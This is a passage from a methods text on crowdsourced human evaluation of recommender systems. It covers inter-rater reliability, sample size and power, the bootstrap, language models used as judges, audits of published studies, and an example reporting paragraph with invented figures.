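Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If differences between films account for 0.3 of a total variance of 1, and workers' strictness, moods and mistakes account for the other 0.7, the ICC is 0.3. Ratings of the same film by two randomly chosen workers would then correlate at about 0.3.

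All of these measures depend on how much the cases differ. If two good systems produce lists of nearly equal quality, even careful workers will have an ICC close to zero. The same workers might have a high ICC on a mixture of good and terrible lists.

### When people really differ

If workers choose films for themselves, Ben will reject *The Fly* and a horror fan will pick it, and neither is wrong. Low agreement may then accurately reflect differences in taste, so weighting votes by agreement, as Habibi and Popescu-Belis did, is a poor method for such questions.

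A researcher can show each worker a few pairs twice, spaced well apart, to tell whether disagreement comes from taste or carelessness. If Ben repeats his own choice 90% of the time but agrees with Carla only 55% of the time, they probably differ in taste. If he repeats his own choice only 55% of the time, he is guessing or does not care. Low agreement is harder to attribute to taste when workers judge what Ana would watch, because they are all judging the same person's preferences, although they can still read her short history in different sensible ways.

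A win rate can be correct even when agreement is low. Suppose that for every pair, 60% of people prefer the model's film, and that workers choose independently. Two workers then agree 52% of the time and kappa is zero, but the 60% win rate is still correct. A researcher comparing systems should also check whether the comparison is stable.

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured split-half reliability for judgments of advertisements inside chatbot answers. People compared versions of the same answer with the advertisement in one of four places. The researchers split the 258 conversations into random halves and estimated from each half how popular the four places were. The estimates matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. This is an easy test to pass because each half gives only four numbers, but it does address whether another set of conversations would lead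 to the same ranking.

### How reliably workers judged film conversations

Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, measured how consistently paid workers judge recommendations made to somebody else. They took 200 conversations from ReDial, a collection in which one Mechanical Turk worker recommends films to another. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 124 native English speakers on Prolific. Each worker read nine of these conversations and a deliberately poor one that served as a check. Workers took the perspective of the person seeking a film and rated 18 qualities of each conversation, such as accuracy, novelty and rapport, from 1 to 5. After dropping seven submissions, the researchers had 1,053 evaluations from 117 workers, with four to eight per conversation.

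The table shows five of the 18 qualities. The researchers estimated the reliability of one worker's rating and of the average of about five workers. The last column shows the result of applying a standard formula to their single-worker figures.

| Quality | One worker | About five workers | Workers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 | 11 |
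| Novelty | 0.22 | 0.59 | 15 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 | 23 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 | 30 |

Müller and colleagues follow a guideline in which reliability below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate and above 0.75 is good. None of the 18 qualities reached good reliability even with five workers, and the reliability of a single worker's rating was poor for all of them.

The formula behind the last column is the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average of k workers from the reliability r of one:

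reliability of k workers = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Solving it for k, with a target of 0.8, gives

k = 0.8 × (1 − r) ÷ (0.2 × r)

For accuracy, this is 0.56 ÷ 0.06 = 9.3, so the researcher needs ten workers. For humanness, it is 0.704 ÷ 0.024 = 29.3, so the researcher needs thirty.

The formula's predictions have been close on Mechanical Turk data. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, had workers rate 353 pairs of words for similarity in meaning, then repeated the exercise. Single ratings from the two runs agreed at 0.574, and averages of 13 ratings agreed at 0.940, close to the 0.946 the formula predicts. The formula assumes that the extra workers are like the first ones. It also does not measure validity. If thirty workers share a wrong idea of Ana, their average rating will be very reliable but wrong.

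The figure for humanness may underestimate the agreement other studies would find. Both speakers in every ReDial conversation were people, so the conversations cannot have differed much in how human the recommender seemed. A study that mixed chatbots with people would give workers clearer differences to rate.

#### The halo effect

Müller and colleagues then averaged the ratings for each conversation and checked which qualities were correlated. Satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase were almost interchangeable. Accuracy, usefulness, ease of use, transparency and two other qualities formed another closely correlated group, which also correlated with the first. The researchers call this a halo effect, in which one overall impression influences the separate ratings. Humanness, rapport, novelty, explainability and interaction adequacy were more distinct, but several of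 these were among the qualities that workers rated least reliably.

Some of the correlation could be real, since accurate suggestions tend to satisfy people. Because the same workers rated all 18 qualities, we can't separate this real link from the halo effect in their data. A researcher could separate the two by asking one group of workers about accuracy and another about satisfaction. One worker's halo effect can't influence another worker's ratings, so any correlation that remained would come from the conversations. The speed of the work probably encouraged the halo effect. The median worker took about 23 minutes to rate ten conversations, which leaves less than eight seconds per rating, including the reading.

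A paper that reports a model's wins on accuracy, usefulness and satisfaction may therefore have one finding rather than three. Müller and colleagues recommend asking a small set of questions, such as satisfaction and usefulness, and having several workers rate each conversation.

#### The zeros in the reliability table

Müller and colleagues also calculated a simpler ICC, called ICC(1), which came out as exactly 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities, including accuracy, where the other method gave 0.30. They attribute the zeros to strict and lenient workers, whose differences drown out the differences between conversations. The formulas do not support this explanation:

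ICC(1) = conversations ÷ (conversations + everything else)

the other method = conversations ÷ (conversations + workers + everything else)

Each word stands for the variance from that source. In ICC(1), strictness is part of "everything else", so it enlarges the denominator in both formulas. If conversations contribute 0.30, strictness 0.25 and the rest 0.45, both formulas give 0.30. The two methods do agree for transparency, at 0.22, and Wong and Paritosh got identical estimates from them on the original word ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, which also doesn't adjust for how strict workers are, was 0.28 for accuracy.

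The more likely cause is that the program estimating the variances got stuck at zero, which can happen when such models fit badly. This is an inference from the published numbers, and anybody can check it by refitting the model with the data and code that Müller and colleagues released. Until somebody does, 0.30 is the figure to use, and the zeros are not evidence that workers cannot judge these conversations.

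### Is the win rate more than luck?

Suppose that the model would win 60% of comparisons if everyone in the world judged them. A study wants a good chance of telling this apart from a 50% tie. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of declaring a winner when there is none, and want an 80% chance (called power) of finding a real difference. The number of judgements needed is

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

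The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false positive and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.5 and the square root are the standard deviations of a single choice when the true win rate is 50% and 60%, respectively. For a true win rate of 55%, the required sample size is about 783.

This assumes independent judgements, as when 194 workers each judge a different viewer. When five workers judge the same pair of films for Ana, their answers overlap, because if *Moon* obviously suits her better, all five will say so. If the answers of two workers on the same pair correlate at 0.3, the researcher has to multiply the number by

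1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2

which gives about 427 judgements, or 430 on 86 pairs with five workers each. Spending the money on more viewers is therefore more efficient than adding workers per viewer, as long as the log has enough viewers. But a study with one worker per pair cannot measure agreement, so it makes sense to have several workers judge some of the pairs.

The workers create a second kind of overlap. Someone who prefers older films leans towards *Titanic* for every viewer they judge. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, works out the effect for recommender data, where users and films overlap in the same way. In terms of a worker study, the uncertainty of an average grows by the factor

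(judgements per worker × worker share) + (judgements per pair × pair share) + remaining share

where the shares are the fractions of the total variance that come from each source. Suppose workers' general leanings account for 5% of the variance, the pairs for 30% and everything else for 65%. The same 430 judgements on 86 pairs are then worth very different amounts:

| Who judges | Factor | Equivalent independent judgements |
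|---|---|---|
| 430 workers, one pair each | 2.20 | 195 |
| 43 workers, ten pairs each | 2.65 | 162 |
| 5 workers, all 86 pairs | 6.45 | 67 |

With 67 independent judgements, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a win rate above 50% only if the true rate is about 67% or more. Worker leanings of 5% are enough to reduce the effective sample to this size, and they would hardly show in a measure of agreement, which is another reason to cap the number of tasks per worker.

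#### Mixed models

A mixed model estimates the lead and both kinds of overlap together. For choices between two films, a common form is

log-odds of choosing the model = overall lead + worker's leaning + pair's leaning

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing the model to the chance of not choosing it, so they are 0 at 50% and about 0.41 at 60%. The program estimates how widely the leanings vary and tests whether the overall lead differs from zero. The researcher can add a term for position on the screen. But with few workers, the estimates can be unstable or fall to zero, as probably happened with ICC(1).

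Ai and colleagues used a related model for comparing more than two options. It gives each option a strength and has separate terms for ties and for the advantage of being shown first. With only two systems and no order effect, the strengths are the same as the win rates with ties dropped. The model is more useful with three or four systems, because it combines all the pairwise comparisons into one ranking.

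#### Resampling workers and pairs

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without such a model. The researcher draws a new data set at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, recalculates the win rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the margin of error. Drawing individual judgements would ignore the fact that some share a worker or an item, so Owen draws workers and items separately and keeps the judgements for which both were drawn. In an example from *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), if a draw contains one participant twice and one item three times, that participant's answer to that item is counted six times.

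Owen's method is conservative. For the 43 workers in the table, it would give a factor of 4.65 instead of 2.65, which makes the margin of error about a third too wide. He suggests correcting this by subtracting twice the variance that the ordinary bootstrap gives. Here the ordinary bootstrap gives a factor of about 1, and 4.65 − 2 = 2.65. With large data sets the excess is too small to matter.

Ignoring who gave which rating makes results look more certain than they are. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated a comparison between two models, one of them made slightly worse on purpose, using safety ratings from 123 people who each rated the same 350 conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation ignored the raters' identities and 0.045 when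 it kept each rater's answers together. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. In a second data set, where the same people rated all 20 online comments in a batch, keeping each rater's answers together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

Pandita and colleagues recommend collecting more ratings per item. Several of their measures test whether a model reproduces the whole spread of opinion about each item, which one or two ratings cannot show. The advice to add viewers has a different aim, which is to estimate a win rate averaged over the items. For either aim, the researcher needs an anonymous code for each worker in the data file, and many public data sets do not have one.

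### Why averaging ratings can mislead

Researchers often rank systems by their average star rating. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, show that this can reverse the true ranking even when every worker is honest. Suppose a worker, Ben, likes each film by some amount between 0 and 5 and rounds it up to whole stars. He likes both films the model recommends at 3.1 and gives each 4 stars. He likes the baseline's two films at 3.9 and 2.9 and gives them 4 and 3 stars. He prefers the baseline on average (3.4 against 3.1), but the model has the higher average star rating (4.0 against 3.5). This reversal can happen only when the real averages are less than one star apart, which is common when a new system is a small improvement on the old one.

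Workers also use different parts of the scale. If two workers each rate *Titanic* one star above *Moon*, and Carla rates *Moon* three stars above *Titanic*, *Moon* has the higher average although two of the three prefer *Titanic*. Carla may care more, or she may just use the whole scale, and a researcher can't tell which from the ratings. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that averages across people make sense only if everybody agrees on what the best and worst possible outputs are. A researcher can show workers a perfect translation and a useless one, but there is no single perfect film for Ana.

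To test an alternative to average star ratings, researchers had 90 crowdworkers read stories by people and by four sizes of the language model GPT-3. They expected workers to prefer each size to the next smaller one, to prefer people to the smallest, and to see no difference between people and the largest. Average star ratings confirmed two of these five expectations. The researchers then tried asking each worker, after five stories from each writer, how likely it was that one was the better writer. Those answers confirmed all five.

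The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The averages did put the four sizes of GPT-3 in the expected order, although two of the gaps were not statistically significant. One of the five confirmations for the new question met only a loose 10% threshold. The researchers also report that both tests had almost perfect power to detect the differences they observed, which is hard to reconcile with non-significant results.

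Asking workers to judge whole systems would also work for films, but they would need to know which lists come from the same system. The labels "A" and "B" would then have to stay the same across viewers, which weakens the blinding.

Side-by-side choices avoid the problem of scales but don't show how large the difference is. A model can win 60% of comparisons narrowly and recommend brutal horror films to families in the other 40%. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that people may reasonably prefer the system that loses more often but never fails badly. A simple precaution is to report how often each system's output got the lowest rating, along with the win rate.

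### A language model as one more rater

Some researchers now use a language model to give verdicts that workers used to give. They can check the model by testing whether it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. By this test o3 did well in *MOSS*, where its kappa with each reviewer (0.52) was about the same as the reviewers' kappa with each other (0.49).

*Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4.1's judgments with those of 47 listeners in a study at Spotify. Each listener saw two lists of three episodes, one from each of two recommenders called Model A and Model B, and said which list suited them better, with ties allowed. GPT-4.1 judged the same lists using a written profile of the person's last 90 days of listening. It agreed with the listener in 31 of the 47 comparisons (66%), while a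 simple program that compared the wording of profiles and episodes agreed in 51%. With so few comparisons, the true figure for GPT-4.1 could be between about 52% and 79%.

The researchers stress that GPT-4.1 and the listeners agreed on a preference for Model A in 20 of 24 comparisons. They agreed in 11 of the other 23. Listeners declared eight ties and GPT-4.1 only one, so in at least seven of the 16 disagreements GPT-4.1 picked a winner where the listener had no preference. When listeners did have a preference, GPT-4.1 matched it in 30 or 31 of 39 cases, or nearly 80%. A team that replaced the listeners with GPT-4.1 would therefore see fewer ties. Because each listener judged their own lists, the study has no rate of agreement between humans to compare with GPT-4.1's overall 66%.

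GPT-4.1 was also too generous. In 17% of single-episode judgements, it called an episode suitable when the listener did not. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found the same tendency. Three people marked about 20% of the facts about a user as relevant to a request, while language models marked 40% to 60%.

Comparisons between models and people can easily favour the model if they score the model against people's median rating but score people against each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined studies of software tasks. In one, nine students rated how readable 124 pieces of code were. Mistral Large's agreement with the students' median rating was 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the students' agreement with each other was only 0.23. But a median of nine ratings is steadier than one student's rating, so it is easier to agree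 with. When each student was compared with the median of the other eight, agreement was 0.40. With only 124 pieces of code, the gap between 0.40 and 0.28 could still be chance. Across all nine comparisons in the paper, the model that the original researchers had found best scored below this human standard. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those older models. Judging code is a different skill from judging films, and newer models may do better, but the same unfair comparison can be made in any field.

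*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal test of whether a model can replace a worker. The test takes several human answers per item, swaps one for the model's answer, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth. If the workers' alpha is 0.30, their disagreement is 0.70, so alpha may fall no lower than 0.23. An earlier version, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), required the same people to judge every item. The new test doesn't, which makes it suitable for crowdsourced data, and about 100 items are often enough. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 data sets. The models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each.

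The test measures whether a model reproduces the judgments workers share, so its designers advise against using it when human agreement is below 0.2. Studies of personal taste may well fall below that level. A model can also pass while consistently misjudging the tastes of a minority, such as horror fans, because the test compares the model with a typical member of the whole group.

Models have position bias too. Ai and colleagues gave eight models the same pairs of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. Even the most consistent models changed about a quarter of their decisions. A researcher who uses a model as a judge should run each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes.

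Using several models helps less than using several people might suggest. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate. The models tended to make the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. This is the calculation that reduced 430 judgements to 195. The panel got 72.0% right and the best single model 71.8%. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled products for online shops, 21 judges were worth about 2.6 votes. Models from the same family shared more mistakes than models from different families, so adding another prompt for the same model achieves least.

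A researcher with a log of real ratings can check a model judge without hiring anyone. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) describes such a check, in which the model predicts ratings that users have already given and the researcher measures the average error. The researcher then ranks several recommenders by the users' ratings and again by the model's, and compares the two rankings. The ranking comparison matters more for choosing a system, because a judge that rates every film one star too high still ranks the recommenders correctly, while one that rates famous films just slightly too high could put Ana's baseline first.

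## Checking a published study and reporting one's own

Most papers describe a crowd evaluation in a paragraph or two, and readers must judge from that whether to believe the result. Nine questions cover most of what matters. The wordings below come from an invented study of film recommendations for viewers like Ana.

| Question | Wording that answers it | Wording that hides the gap |
|---|---|---|
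| What did workers judge, and for whom? | "Which film would this viewer enjoy more?" | "Workers assessed recommendation quality" |
| What stood on the screen? | "Five films the viewer had rated, then two posters with plots of 40 to 60 words" | "Workers saw the outputs of both systems" |
| Which baseline? | "The service's current recommender, the best of three in our offline test" | "Our model clearly beats the baseline" |
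| Was the order random? | "A script drew the order afresh for each worker and viewer" | "The two films appeared side by side" |
| Who was blind? | "Workers saw no system names; the analyst knew only K and R until exclusions were final" | "The evaluation was blind" |
| How many workers? | "31 workers, 20 viewers each, five workers per viewer" | "We collected 620 judgements" |
| Who was excluded? | "Five of 36, under rules fixed beforehand; with them the win rate is 56%" | "We removed low-quality responses" |
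| How far did workers agree? | "Krippendorff's alpha 0.30, on all pairs" | "Agreement was high" |
| What did the test count as one observation? | "We resampled workers and viewers" | "p < 0.01" |

Every sentence in the right-hand column could be true of a well-run study, so reviewers accept them. Some gaps are worse than others. If the researchers release each judgement with a code for the worker, a reader can recompute the agreement and the test. But the reader can't use the data to find out what question the workers read, or use statistics to correct a comparison with a weak baseline.

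These gaps are common. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 papers on text generation by hand against 20 criteria of this kind, giving credit for any information, however thin. Only about half of the papers included guidelines for the evaluators or a reason for the qualities they measured, and sample size calculations were very rare. Judging what a paper reports was also hard. After three weeks of training, the helpers who coded the papers matched the lead researchers on 81% of the yes-or-no questions, a kappa of only 0.51. Quick audits by one person, including those below, will therefore get some details wrong.

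### A fashion recommender tested against chance

Sevegnani, Seshadri and colleagues built WhisperLite, which recommends clothes in response to a written request such as "Looking to update my wardrobe" (*Contrastive Learning for Interactive Recommendation in Fashion*, 2022). The requests came from customers of a styling service, whose human stylists had already chosen items in response.

For the Mechanical Turk test, the researchers sampled 1,500 outputs from WhisperLite and a system that ranked items at random. Each output consisted of one request and three, five or seven items. Three workers rated each output, for a total of 4,500 ratings. Workers answered "How relevant are these items based on the text request?" on a scale from 1 ("Definitely irrelevant") to 5 ("Definitely relevant"), where 3 meant "Not sure". They had to hold Masters status, have completed at least 500 HITs with more than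 80% accepted, and live in an English-speaking country. The researchers recoded ratings of 1 and 2 as −1, 3 as 0, and 4 and 5 as +1.

| Items per list | Random system | WhisperLite |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.31 ± 0.37 | 0.52 ± 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.31 ± 0.38 | 0.72 ± 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.38 ± 0.35 | 0.59 ± 0.27 |

Sevegnani and colleagues report the question, the scale and the entry requirements, which is more than many papers do. They do not report an agreement figure, a significance test, the pay, an exclusion rule or the number of workers.

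The scores support the modest claim that workers found WhisperLite's lists more relevant than the random system's. Luck in which outputs were chosen is unlikely to explain the difference. If the 1,500 outputs split evenly into the table's six cells, each average rests on 250 outputs. The smallest gap (0.21) would then be about 2.6 standard errors, even if the three workers on each output always gave the same answer.

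Differences between the workers are harder to dismiss. The researchers ran the two systems as separate tasks so that a comparison would not bias workers, but they do not state whether the same people did both. WhisperLite's score rises by 0.20 from three items to five, then falls by 0.13 at seven. There is no obvious reason for relevance to peak at five items. If the score changed because different people rated each length, then changing workers can shift a score about as much as changing systems did.

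The random system also did suspiciously well. An average of 0.31 means that between 31% and 66% of the ratings were favourable, depending on how many workers answered "Not sure". Vague requests may explain some of this, since almost any garment updates a wardrobe, and so may lenient workers. The lists may also not have been very random. In the offline test, the random system's first item was one of the stylist's own choices half of the time, so stylists' choices must have made up about half of the candidates. If the workers' lists came from the same candidates, which the paper leaves unclear, many of the random system's recommendations were items that stylists had chosen.

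The most important omission from the worker study is a comparison with BM25, a standard keyword search method that the researchers tested only offline. On NDCG, a score that rewards placing relevant items near the top, BM25 reached 0.786, WhisperLite 0.809 and the random system 0.696. BM25 did much worse on other offline measures, so WhisperLite might well have beaten it with workers too. But the worker study doesn't help a shop choose between WhisperLite and keyword search. Having workers rate the stylists' selections, which were already in the data, would also have shown how high a good list scores.

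Two details in the write-up could mislead a hurried reader. The researchers describe the ± figures as the variability of the judgements, and conclude from the larger ones that the ratings of random lists are less reliable. The figures may measure the spread among the three workers on each output. They are too small to be the standard deviation of the individual scores, because scores of −1, 0 and 1 that average 0.31 have a standard deviation of at least 0.46, and they are far too large to be standard errors. The researchers also write that "users preferred" WhisperLite's recommendations, but the raters were not the service's customers and the researchers never asked anyone to choose between the systems.

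### A serendipity study that kept only matching verdicts

In *Engineering Serendipity through Recommendations of Items with Atypical Aspects*, Aditya, Bunescu and colleagues (2025) present a system for recommending places with a pleasant surprise, such as a café that stocks old Batman comics. The system finds unusual features in Yelp reviews of restaurants, hotels and hair salons, and estimates how much each would appeal to a given user. Mechanical Turk workers provided the ratings used to judge these estimates. Each worker read a user's profile and a review with one feature highlighted, then rated the feature's usefulness to that user as none, low, medium or high.

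Aditya and colleagues print the instructions, worked examples and task screen, so readers know exactly what workers judged. Their description of the crowdsourcing omits the number of workers and their qualifications and pay.

Three workers rated each case, and the researchers kept only the cases on which at least two gave the same answer. That left 4,770 of 6,374, or 75%. This rule lets a lot of noise through. If three workers click at random among four options, the chance that all three differ is 3/4 × 2/4 = 3/8, so the rule would still accept 62.5% of cases.

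The rule can also drop cases with mild disagreement and keep cases with strong disagreement. If three workers answer low, medium and high, they roughly agree that the feature has some appeal, but the rule drops the case. If two answer none and one answers high, the rule keeps it, although one worker contradicts the others. The researchers report disagreement as the standard deviation of the three answers, with neighbouring levels one point apart, which gives 0.82 for the dropped case and 1.41 for the kept one. For hotels, the median disagreement rose from 0.81 to 0.94 after the filtering, so in at least half of the accepted hotel cases one worker was two or more levels away from the other two.

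The average disagreement before filtering was 0.68 for restaurants, 0.78 for hair salons and 0.80 for hotels. Random clicking would give about 0.83 if all four answers were equally popular. They probably weren't, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the hotel labels are close to guesses.

Filtering out cases on which workers disagree favours easy cases. Suppose three workers each choose one of four answers, and a case is kept if at least two of them agree. Half of the cases are easy, and each worker gives the obvious answer 90% of the time, so about 98% of these cases are kept. The other half are hard, and workers choose at random among the four answers, so 62.5% are kept. Easy cases then make up 61% of the data instead of 50%. A model that gets 90% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones right would score 65% on all the cases but 71% on those kept.

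Aditya and colleagues tested GPT-4 only on the cases that remained after filtering. With examples chosen to suit each case, it scored between 67% and 76%, counting a neighbouring level as half right. Its score on the 1,604 discarded cases is unknown. The researchers could have kept every case by using the middle of the three answers, which always exists on an ordered scale, so that low, medium and high counted as medium. Separate scores for unanimous, two-to-one and three-way cases would have shown directly how difficulty affected GPT-4's score.

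GPT-4 wrote the user profiles, which also limits what the workers' labels can establish. The researchers had it build each profile around features drawn at random from the same reviews. GPT-4 then judged how well features matched profiles, using the guidelines the workers had followed. The scores therefore show that GPT-4 can apply those guidelines for matching hobbies to features about as the majority of workers did, in cases where there was a majority. The final rankings correlated with the reference rankings at about 0.64 on Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. The researchers call the reference rankings "ground truth", but these come from hand-marked features and workers' labels, not from real users' choices. Nobody visited a café either, so we don't know whether the recommendations would pleasantly surprise people.

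### A study on an unnamed platform

*HARPO* (Raj, Jha and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that recommends films and clothes in conversation. In the main text, "three expert annotators" rate 200 samples from each of three collections, including the ReDial film conversations. An appendix describes the raters as fluent English speakers with experience of similar tasks, recruited through "a standard crowdsourcing platform", so it is unclear whether they were specialists or ordinary crowdworkers. The paper says they were paid at or above "local minimum wage standards" but gives no amount or country.

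Raj and colleagues report that HARPO got an average overall rating of 4.01 out of 5 on ReDial, against 3.46 for GPT-4. They do not mention blinding or random order, and they allowed raters to skip unclear cases without reporting how many they skipped. They state that agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, exceeds 0.72 throughout, but their table has a 0.71, a minor slip. All the values are surprisingly high for a measure that gives no credit for near misses on a five-point scale. When Müller and colleagues had Prolific workers rate ReDial conversations, the reliability of a single rating of accuracy was 0.30. The two measures differ, and training the raters together could explain much of the gap, but Raj and colleagues describe only a short briefing with examples.

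The ratings therefore show that three people preferred HARPO's answers, under conditions that another team could not recreate. The researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that the human assessment was small.

### When somebody repeats an evaluation

ReproHum is a project in which laboratories repeat published human evaluations of language technology. In 2023 its organisers reported that only 13% of the papers they considered were practical to repeat and had enough information available, including what they could get from the original researchers. All but one of the experiments they then selected had flaws that made a faithful repeat hardly worthwhile, so they decided to standardise each experiment first and then have it repeated twice.

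Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated a study that resembles a recommender study with a ground truth, a baseline and a model. For each of 40 inputs, evaluators ranked three explanations of a fact-checking verdict by coverage. One explanation was a gold standard, and models wrote the other two. The new results varied slightly from the original ones but supported the same conclusions about the models. Loakman and Lin also reanalysed the original raw results, which they could do only because those results still existed.

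In *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), another ReproHum team repeated a test of software that detects missing or added content in translations. The original covered English to German and English to Chinese, but the team repeated only the German half because it could find skilled evaluators only for that language. A lack of suitable evaluators may therefore prevent a full repeat even when a study is well documented.

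A couple of successful replications like Loakman and Lin's cannot show how often rankings hold up. The studies that get repeated are also a biased sample, because a laboratory can repeat only what somebody documented. If careful documentation goes with careful work, the repeated studies will look more dependable than the rest of the literature.

These experiments concern generated text, and I see two reasons to expect recommendations to fare worse.

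A reader can check from the screen whether an explanation covers the evidence, but not whether Ana would enjoy *Solaris*. Recommendations also go out of date as a shop changes its stock, prices and photographs, so a later team can rebuild the original screens only if somebody saved them. Reports of recommendation studies probably omit needed information too, since the fashion and serendipity papers have the usual gaps. Mechanical Turk's closure rules out an exact repeat of any study run there, however well it was written up.

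### Templates, and a paragraph to copy

Shimorina and Belz designed *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) to collect the details that repeat studies need. It is an online form with a guide, and scripts convert the answers into a document that researchers can publish with their paper. *With a Little Help from the Authors* was published with such a document. The datasheet is now at version 3.0.

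Each sheet describes one experiment, which compares a set of systems directly in a single design and may measure several qualities. A team that tests the same recommenders both blind and labelled should probably fill in two sheets. The form also accepts human-written outputs in place of a system's, so it can describe a condition that shows real users' choices.

*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 of the questions in short form and notes that researchers can answer most of them before the study starts. Some are easy to forget, such as how the team selected the outputs, what training evaluators received, how freely they could choose when and how fast to work, and whether they could give feedback. None of the 20 directly covers blinding or whose taste the evaluators should judge by, so a recommender team should add questions on both. A completed form doesn't guarantee accurate answers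 because, as Mei and colleagues note, researchers fill in such checklists themselves and reviewers rarely audit them.

The datasheet belongs in an appendix, and the paper itself still needs a readable account. Here is one for the film example, with invented numbers:

> Between 12 and 16 October 2026, 36 UK residents on Prolific judged film recommendations for viewers taken from the service's log. Each screen showed five films with one viewer's ratings, and below them one film from the new model and one from the service's current recommender, an item-neighbourhood method that had beaten two others offline. Both films had a poster of the same size, a plot summary of 40 to 60 words and no predicted rating. Workers answered "Which film would this viewer enjoy more?" by choosing a film or a tie, and then marked each film as suitable or unsuitable for the viewer. The instructions stated that a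 program had chosen every film. A script randomised the left-right order for each worker and viewer. Each worker judged recommendations for 20 viewers and answered ten questions with known answers. Under rules fixed beforehand, the team excluded three workers who got more than two of those questions wrong and two who chose the same side at least 19 times in 20. Replacements brought every viewer to five judgements, giving 620 judgements for 124 viewers by 31 workers. The analyst knew the systems only as K and R until the exclusions were final. The new model won 310 comparisons, lost 217 and tied 93. With ties split, its win rate is 57.5% (95% interval 51% to 64%, allowing for repeated workers and viewers), or 56% with the excluded workers included. Workers marked 68% of the new model's films as suitable, and 61% of the current recommender's. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.30, with a tie counted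 as halfway between the two films. All 36 workers received $4.50 for a median of 21 minutes, about $13 an hour. The data file lists every judgement with codes for the worker, the viewer and the position on the screen.

The sample size is based on the shares of variance assumed in the earlier calculation for Ana's study. With 20 judgements per worker and five per viewer, 620 judgements are equivalent to about 197 independent ones, just over the 194 her study needed. The invented team also avoided using the most-watched films as its baseline, because workers would soon have recognised the list.

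These results support stating in the abstract that Prolific workers more often expected the new model's film to suit a stranger, by a margin that could be as small as one percentage point. The claim "Users prefer our model" would require data from actual users.
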